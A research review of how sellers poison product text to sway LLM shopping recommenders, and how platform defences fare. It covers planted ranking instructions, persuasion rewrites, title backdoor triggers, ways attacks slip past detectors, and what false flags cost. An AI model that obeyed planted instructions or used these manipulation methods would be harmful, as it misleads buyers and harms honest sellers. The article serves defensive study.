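Yin and colleagues describe Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as a RAG system and cite Amazon's figure that shoppers who use it are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Those shoppers may already be closer to buying, so the figure doesn't show that Rufus causes the purchases. Either way, a product recommended there reaches people who are more likely to buy.

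ChatGPT can read live product pages through its search feature. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets users buy inside ChatGPT, and a protocol for AI-assisted purchases. Etsy was the first marketplace to offer Instant Checkout. Allouah and colleagues expect such protocols to give agents structured product data instead of web pages. When the researchers gave their agents a plain text list, the agents still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" badge.

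These accounts show that seller text can reach the models, but not how much weight it gets beside price, ratings and sales history. The incentive is therefore a reason to expect that sellers will try to manipulate the models, but not evidence of how often they would succeed.

Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four listings and varied how many carried an attack. They found that a listing did better with an attack than without one, whatever its rivals did, but when many carried attacks, all of them did worse than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings carried attacks.

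### Where does marketing end and manipulation begin?

Web search has long had rules on manipulating page text. According to Nestaas and colleagues, Google's guidance encourages descriptive web addresses and image descriptions but forbids stuffing pages with keywords. A seller who adds a phrase that shoppers often type could be following the advice or breaking the rule, depending on how heavily they use such phrases.

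One could argue that most of this is marketing, since matching a page to likely queries is accepted practice. Frey and Ethayarajh distinguish a "mecha-nudge", which changes how a choice is presented to an AI agent without making it materially worse for people, from prompt injection, which acts on the model directly and takes options away. The rewrites in the mock shop would probably count as mecha-nudges. They might even help buyers if an agent had overlooked a feature that the old description explained badly.

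One reason to call it manipulation is that models easily treat what they read as true. Nestaas and colleagues argue that a site claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is likely to be recommended to a user who asks for exactly that, even if the claim is false. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for product descriptions, includes superlatives and unverifiable guarantees among its 14 attacks. Human shoppers have learned to discount phrases like "the world's best", but language models may not have. Caville and colleagues found that their models did not consistently identify planted claims as manipulation.

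The two sides disagree partly because they apply different tests. If the test is whether the text is true, the tour operator's invented review score fails, but an accurate listing that contains a ranking instruction would pass. *E-GEO* includes an attack of this kind. If the test is whether the text gives the model instructions, the invented score passes and the listing fails. A platform that wants to catch both kinds of manipulation needs both tests, and the truth test is much harder to apply because someone has to check the claims.

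Neither rule covers an accurate rewrite like the one that raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. That rewrite took sales from rivals without improving the product, but it harmed buyers only if the case suited them less than what they would otherwise have bought. Allouah and colleagues could not measure this harm because their shoppers had no stated needs and no product was defined as the right choice. Until someone measures it, platforms have good reason to forbid false claims and planted instructions, but little evidence for forbidding honest text written for an AI reader.

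## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence in published tests blocks every kind of metadata poisoning. Detectors catch most attacks that resemble the ones they were built for, and rewriting every description weakens a wider range of attacks, but both also harm honest sellers. Other plausible measures, such as delaying edits or watching for sudden rank changes, are supported mostly by reasoning about how the attacks work rather than by tests.

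### Checks when a seller uploads new text

A platform can compare each new description with the one it replaces and review large changes, but the size of a change is a poor sign of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar altered beauty-product titles were to the originals. Ordinary promotional rewrites by GPT-3.5 averaged a similarity of 0.82, as did the word-substitution attack that raised exposure sixfold. The punctuation attack scored 0.88, so a limit strict enough to flag it would also flag a typical promotional rewrite. The comparison also requires an unmanipulated earlier version, which a new listing doesn't have.

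A provenance record stores who wrote each piece of text, when, and from which account. It helps against outsiders who edit other people's items, such as someone who changes the tags on a rival's film. It also shows the operator which text to restore after an attack and which training examples to remove. But sellers who poison their own listings have permission to edit them, so the record shows nothing unusual.

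Delaying the indexing of edits would slow attackers who test many drafts on the live recommender. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, the search method TAP ran the re-ranker an average of 74 times per target, twice for each draft, so it tried about 37 drafts. If the platform indexed one edit per listing per day, that search would take more than five weeks.

Attackers can avoid the delay by developing their texts on their own model. TAP's texts were developed on Llama-3.1-8B, where they gained 0.179 on a scale that scores a move from last to first place as 1. The same texts gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.187 on Mistral-7B and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini. A delay also holds up honest corrections, although a platform could exempt prices and stock levels.

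### Can a filter recognise poisoned text before indexing?

If a platform rejects text before indexing, that text never reaches the retriever, the re-ranker or later training data. The simplest filter rejects text with high perplexity. It is designed to catch strings optimised with gradients, and it misses poisoned text that reads naturally. When Yu and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag about 1% of honest texts, it caught 3% of CORE's reasoning texts and 5% of its reviews.

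Perplexity filters also need a separate threshold for each catalogue. A threshold that Yu and colleagues set on their own data caught only 22% of 1,776 published StealthRank texts. Short titles are a particular problem because genuine ones already have high perplexity. In the sports data used by Zhang and colleagues, average perplexity was 2,159 for the original titles and 2,071 after word substitution, so the attack made the titles look slightly more natural.

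An LLM judge can look for persuasion instead of odd wording. In SCI-Defense, Yu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini score each description from 0 to 1 on their five persuasive devices, such as appeals to authority. The final score is either a weighted average of the five or a boost based on the highest one, $m$, whichever is larger:

$$b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

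The system flags an item when its score reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. A highest device score of 0.8 gives a boost of 0.59, which is enough for a flag, while 0.7 gives 0.53, which usually isn't. A single high-scoring device therefore decides nearly every case, and the platform can tell the seller which one it was. Two simpler checks test for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

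In a test on 1,152 CORE texts, SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of reasoning texts and 96.2% of reviews, while flagging 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three. On web pages it caught only 50% of reasoning texts and 77% of reviews. The detector's model, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the attacks and ranked the items, which may have made the attacks easier for it to recognise. The paper, which lists TopCited.ai as an affiliation, says SCI-Defense is in use there, but all its results come from offline tests.

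Yu and colleagues then tried other attacks without changing the thresholds. SCI-Defense caught all 240 texts that used fake endorsements or invented popularity. It caught 26% of the texts that gently blended several kinds of persuasion, and one of the 120 that listed every conceivable use for a product. Those lists still improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

Shorter attacks also got past SCI-Defense. Yu and colleagues cut the CORE texts until the whole listing was no longer than an honest one, as an attacker who knew about a length check might. The cuts alone reduced the share that reached the top three from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%, and SCI-Defense then lowered it only to between 15% and 19%. Yu and colleagues leave a full test against attackers who know the judge's criteria to future work.

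Nimase and colleagues asked a different judge, Qwen2.5-14B, whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system. They set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of honest descriptions. Both studies had GPT-4o-mini rewrite descriptions in similar styles, so the next table compares how often each judge flagged the rewrites.

| Rewriting style | Yu and colleagues (1.2% of honest texts flagged) | Nimase and colleagues (6% flagged) |
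|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 70% | 76% |
| Added citations | 13% | 63% |
| Added statistics | 3% | 74% |
| Authoritative tone | 2% | 10% |

The two systems' judgments differ most on statistics, though neither judge checks whether a statistic is true. Yu and colleagues told their judge to give ordinary facts a low score because honest listings are full of numbers. The other study's looser threshold also explains some of the difference.

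Nimase and colleagues also restored the original text wherever the judge had flagged an edit, then measured how much the attacks still gained. This reduced the gain from rewriting in several styles at once only from 0.125 to 0.108, because most of the edits the judge flagged had failed to promote the item. Filtering with a simple list of promotional words and phrases cut the gain to 0.015. But the list flagged only 19% of edits with added statistics, while the judge caught most of them.

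With both filters in place, no rewriting style gained more than 0.046. The strongest remaining attack was TAP with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacking model, whose gain fell from 0.177 to 0.081. Together the filters flagged 10% of honest descriptions. None of the attackers had tuned their text against the judge, and one who did would probably do better.

### Detectors trained on examples

Yin and colleagues tested three detectors that anyone can download. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are safety classifiers, while Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller model that detects prompt injection. The researchers then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on product listings from 104 queries, with equal numbers of unaltered and altered texts, and tested it on new queries.

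The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its flags are right. Half the products were poisoned in every column except the last, where about one in ten was.

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, one in ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 79.2% |
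| CORE, review | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% |
| CORE, reasoning | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| StealthRank | 25.7% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% | 82.6% |
| RAF | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 76.2% |
| STS | 73.8% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 98.6% | 82.1% |

No off-the-shelf detector worked against all seven attacks, and none reliably caught CORE's texts, which were the most successful end to end. Fine-tuning a detector fixed this, and Yin and colleagues give its F1 as 97.3% in their introduction, though their results average 96.9%.

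When one product in ten was poisoned, average F1 fell to 81.2% and about 29% of flags were wrong. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of honest products, which explains most of it. The results imply that the detector wrongly flagged around 3% of honest products in the balanced test. At that rate, about 20% of flags would be wrong with nine honest products for every poisoned one.

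The detector's high scores may not carry over to new attacks, because its training data included all seven attacks and only the test queries and products were new. CORE's texts also follow a template with recurring headings, and the detector may have learned the template instead of the manipulation. Leaving one attack out of the training data and testing on it would help show which it learned. Yin and colleagues did not report such a test, or one with an attacker who knew about the detector.

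Ning and colleagues trained P-Scanner for the narrower task of finding backdoor triggers in titles. One LLM generates triggers, which the researchers insert into honest titles, and a second LLM learns to detect the altered titles. The first model then learns to produce more of the triggers that the second one missed. P-Scanner removes any candidates it flags before the recommender ranks them.

The table shows results for LastFM music recommendations, where the trigger is a short code at the end of a title. The right-hand column shows how much each defence worsens ordinary recommendations when no item carries the code.

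| Defence | Model picks the marked item | Model picks the right item, no code present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 50.4% |
| Safety instruction to the recommender | 99.2% | 52.1% |
| Asking an LLM to explain and check the choice | 100% | 41.7% |
| Deleting random characters | 75.2% | 12.6% |
| Changing the user's history and comparing results | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Paraphrasing every title | 4.5% | 30.1% |
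| P-Scanner | 0% | 41.0% |

P-Scanner also cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% or less on film and game data. The share of correct choices fell by 2 to 9 percentage points across the three datasets, probably because the scanner also removed some legitimate items. The scanner is unlikely to catch persuasive claims, because it looks for words that don't belong in a title.

The trigger-writing LLM may be unnecessary. When the trigger appeared at a random position in the title, a scanner trained only on randomly sampled triggers stopped every attack, as the full version did, and preserved slightly more correct choices on two of the three datasets. Ning and colleagues still say the full version did best. The trigger was new to the scanner, but they did not test triggers designed to evade it.

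### Rewriting every description

Rewriting removes the exact wording that some attacks depend on. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to correct spelling, grammar and substituted words in altered titles, then measured exposure again on beauty products.

| Attack | Exposure before attack | After attack | After rewriting | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.46% | 2.13% | 0.59% | 92% |
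| Punctuation | 0.46% | 1.65% | 0.60% | 88% |
| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 0.46% | 2.84% | 2.01% | 35% |
| Word substitution (BertAttack) | 0.46% | 2.71% | 2.04% | 29% |

Rewriting titles with GPT-3.5 almost eliminated the gains from typos and punctuation but left most of the gain from word substitution. On sports products, it removed only 3% of the gain from TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. A substituted word is correctly spelled and often fits the sentence, so GPT-3.5 had little to correct. Recommendation quality barely changed, but Zhang and colleagues appear to have rewritten only the altered titles. A platform would have to rewrite every title, because it doesn't know which ones an attacker has changed.

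Accuracy falls further when the defence rewrites every item. In the LastFM test by Ning and colleagues, paraphrasing every title lowered the share of correct choices from 50.4% to 30.1%. That recommender had learned from the original titles, so rewriting may have removed details it relied on.

Yu and colleagues compared their detector, SCI-Defense, with paraphrasing and truncation on 105 CORE attacks that had reached the top three. Paraphrasing every candidate blocked 98 of them. Cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104, as did SCI-Defense. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and truncation 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Truncation worked well here mainly because CORE adds its text at the end, so the result gives little evidence of how well it would block claims placed near the beginning.

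Paraphrasing worked better than the detector, SCI-Defense, against subtler rewrites. Yu and colleagues tested both on 51 rewrites that had promoted an item by adding quotations, citations, statistics, keywords or an authoritative tone. Paraphrasing blocked 35 of them and SCI-Defense blocked 10. However, paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of the 44 items that had ranked in the top three after a legitimate improvement in style, while SCI-Defense pushed out none.

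Paraphrasing metadata doesn't check whether it is true, so a false claim can remain after rewording. Generating new metadata has the same weakness, and the Bari group's film tests gave no good evidence that it protects the attacked items.

### Changes to the re-ranker

An operator can mark item text as data and tell the language model to ignore any instructions inside it. This could help against planted commands but not against false claims, and it has no effect on retrieval.

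Separating the items from each other is not enough. Yin and colleagues tested a pipeline that sent each product to Qwen3-8B in its own numbered message, and planted instructions still put the product that carried them in the top five for most queries in the frozen test. The prompt did not warn the model about instructions in product text, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would help. The safety instruction in the LastFM test had no effect, but this is weak evidence about prompt injection because that test used a backdoor, which works through what the model learned in training and not through a command.

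If the re-ranker scores items one at a time, a seller's criticism of a competitor can help only by making the seller's own product look better. Planted instructions can still raise an item's score, and Nimase and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did this to a re-ranker that rates each document separately.

Their own tests suggest that scoring items separately changes which edits succeed. On a cross-encoder, which rates each item alone, adding statistics slightly lowered an item's rank instead of raising it. But TAP still gained 0.129, and StealthRank gained 0.115, compared with 0.031 on Llama. The cross-encoder is also a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring.

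Ratings and sales history could also limit the effect of altered text, but Yin and colleagues, who suggest this, did not test it. Suppose a recommender combines a text score and a behaviour score:

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{behaviour}}$$

An honest product scores 0.70 on text and 0.60 on behaviour, while a poisoned one with few buyers scores 0.90 and 0.20. The poisoned product ranks higher only if $\lambda$, the weight on behaviour, is below one third. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the honest product scores 0.65 overall and the poisoned one 0.55.

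A new product with an excellent, honest description would have the same scores as the poisoned one, so it would rank lower too. Relying on user behaviour also gives attackers more reason to create fake profiles.

Shortening the candidate list can remove more altered items before they reach the final model, but it hardly affected direct instructions in the product-search pipeline. Retrieval also filters out some attacks by accident. Both methods also remove relevant unaltered items, and neither stops text that improves an item's match with the query.

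### Watching for sudden rank changes

A platform can also check how an item's ranking changes after an edit. An item that jumps from fortieth place to third in many users' lists deserves attention, especially if its text changed the day before. This check could catch any attack with a large, sudden effect, whatever its wording.

Ranks can also change without an attack. A price cut, a new season or a model update can move many items, and reordering the candidates in the prompt can change a ranking by itself. The platform can isolate the effect of a new description by ranking the same list with the old description and then the new one, using the same set of shuffled orders for both. Nimase and colleagues used this method to measure attacks, with ten orders per list.

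This kind of check takes 20 re-ranker runs per list. If sellers edit 50,000 listings and the platform tests each on five lists, the checks will take five million runs. Checking only items whose exposure has already jumped would make more sense. The platform would also have to re-run retrieval to catch items that an edit had brought onto new candidate lists.

Comparing an item's ranking before and after a text change cannot show whether a rise is deserved, since an honest seller who adds that a tent is waterproof should also move up. An attacker could also avoid a sudden jump by making many small edits, unless the platform compares the current text with a much older version.

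Ning and colleagues tested a related method that changes parts of a user's history and checks whether the recommendation stays the same. If it does, a backdoor may be responsible, because a normal recommendation should depend on what the user likes. This defence reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 85%, depending on the dataset and the trigger's position in the title. It did little harm to ordinary recommendations, but too many attacks still succeeded for it to be enough on its own.

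### What do false flags mean for honest sellers?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when few listings are poisoned. Suppose 1,000 of a marketplace's 1,000,000 listings are poisoned, and its detector catches 97% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest listings. It will flag 970 poisoned listings and 9,990 honest ones, so about 9% of its flags will be correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

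$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of listings that are poisoned, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of honest listings that it flags. The next table applies this to the same marketplace. The second and third rows assume that the detectors would perform as they did in their authors' tests.

| What the platform checks | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
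|---|---|---|---|
| All listings, example detector | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| All listings, SCI-Defense | 929 | 11,988 | 7% |
| All listings, fine-tuned Prompt Guard | about 970 | about 28,000 | 3% |
| 50,000 recently edited listings, example detector | 970 | 490 | 66% |

The last row assumes that all 1,000 poisoned listings were recently edited. Checking only recent edits then makes each flag far more reliable, because it skips 950,000 honest listings that could only produce false alarms. The share of poisoned listings on real platforms is unknown, so the real figures could be better or much worse.

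If the platform automatically demoted every flagged listing, as SCI-Defense does, the example detector would demote about ten honest listings for each manipulated one it caught. Human review would prevent some of this harm, but reviewing all 10,960 flags at five minutes each would take about 913 hours. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest listing in 1,000.

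A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If both had to flag a listing, and they were equally accurate with independent errors, they would catch 941 poisoned listings and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones. Real detectors would probably share many false alarms, because both would tend to flag honest but pushy descriptions.

When Yu and colleagues removed appeals to authority from their judge's criteria, false flags fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and the detector caught just as many CORE attacks. This suggests that honest sellers with several genuine certificates or endorsements are at particular risk of being falsely flagged. Yu and colleagues kept the criterion because it targets attacks that use fake endorsements.

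Writing habits also differ between product categories. Nimase and colleagues set their judge to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four datasets, and it flagged 43% of those in a fifth. The fifth dataset has only 30 products, but the difference is large enough that a platform should check its thresholds separately for each part of its catalogue.

Platforms can limit the damage by restoring the last accepted description instead of demoting the product. The seller would lose the benefit of the edit but keep their earlier position. Telling sellers which passage or device caused the flag would also give them something specific to appeal. Yu and colleagues designed their system to record the cause.

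### Why plausible praise is the hardest case

Detectors can look for planted instructions and gradient-optimised strings because these differ from ordinary product descriptions. Fluent praise is harder to detect because honest sellers also call their products reliable, popular or the ideal choice. A filter strict enough to catch all such praise would also flag much ordinary marketing.

Both judges flagged text with an authoritative tone only slightly more often than honest text. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, authoritative rewrites kept 0.078 of their 0.083 gain after the judge filtered them, and over 90% of the items they had moved to first place passed the filter. Typical phrases in these descriptions might be false, but their wording would not show it.

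The gain from a single confident rewrite is small, at 0.083, which is less than one place in a list of ten. Yu and colleagues found that authoritative rewrites put the product in the top three for 7.7% of queries, compared with 7.1% without an edit. Attackers who test many natural-sounding drafts and keep the best pose a greater risk, since TAP's strongest texts kept nearly half their gain after both of Nimase and colleagues' filters were applied.

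Yu and colleagues suggest adding a second check that compares claims with the catalogue and the query. A platform could verify a battery's capacity against the manufacturer's data, or a sales claim against its own records. This would catch false claims that cannot be recognised from their style. It could not verify that a product is "the ultimate choice", because no record could prove or disprove that. Asking the re-ranker to ignore such praise, or removing it before ranking, might limit its effect without penalising the seller.
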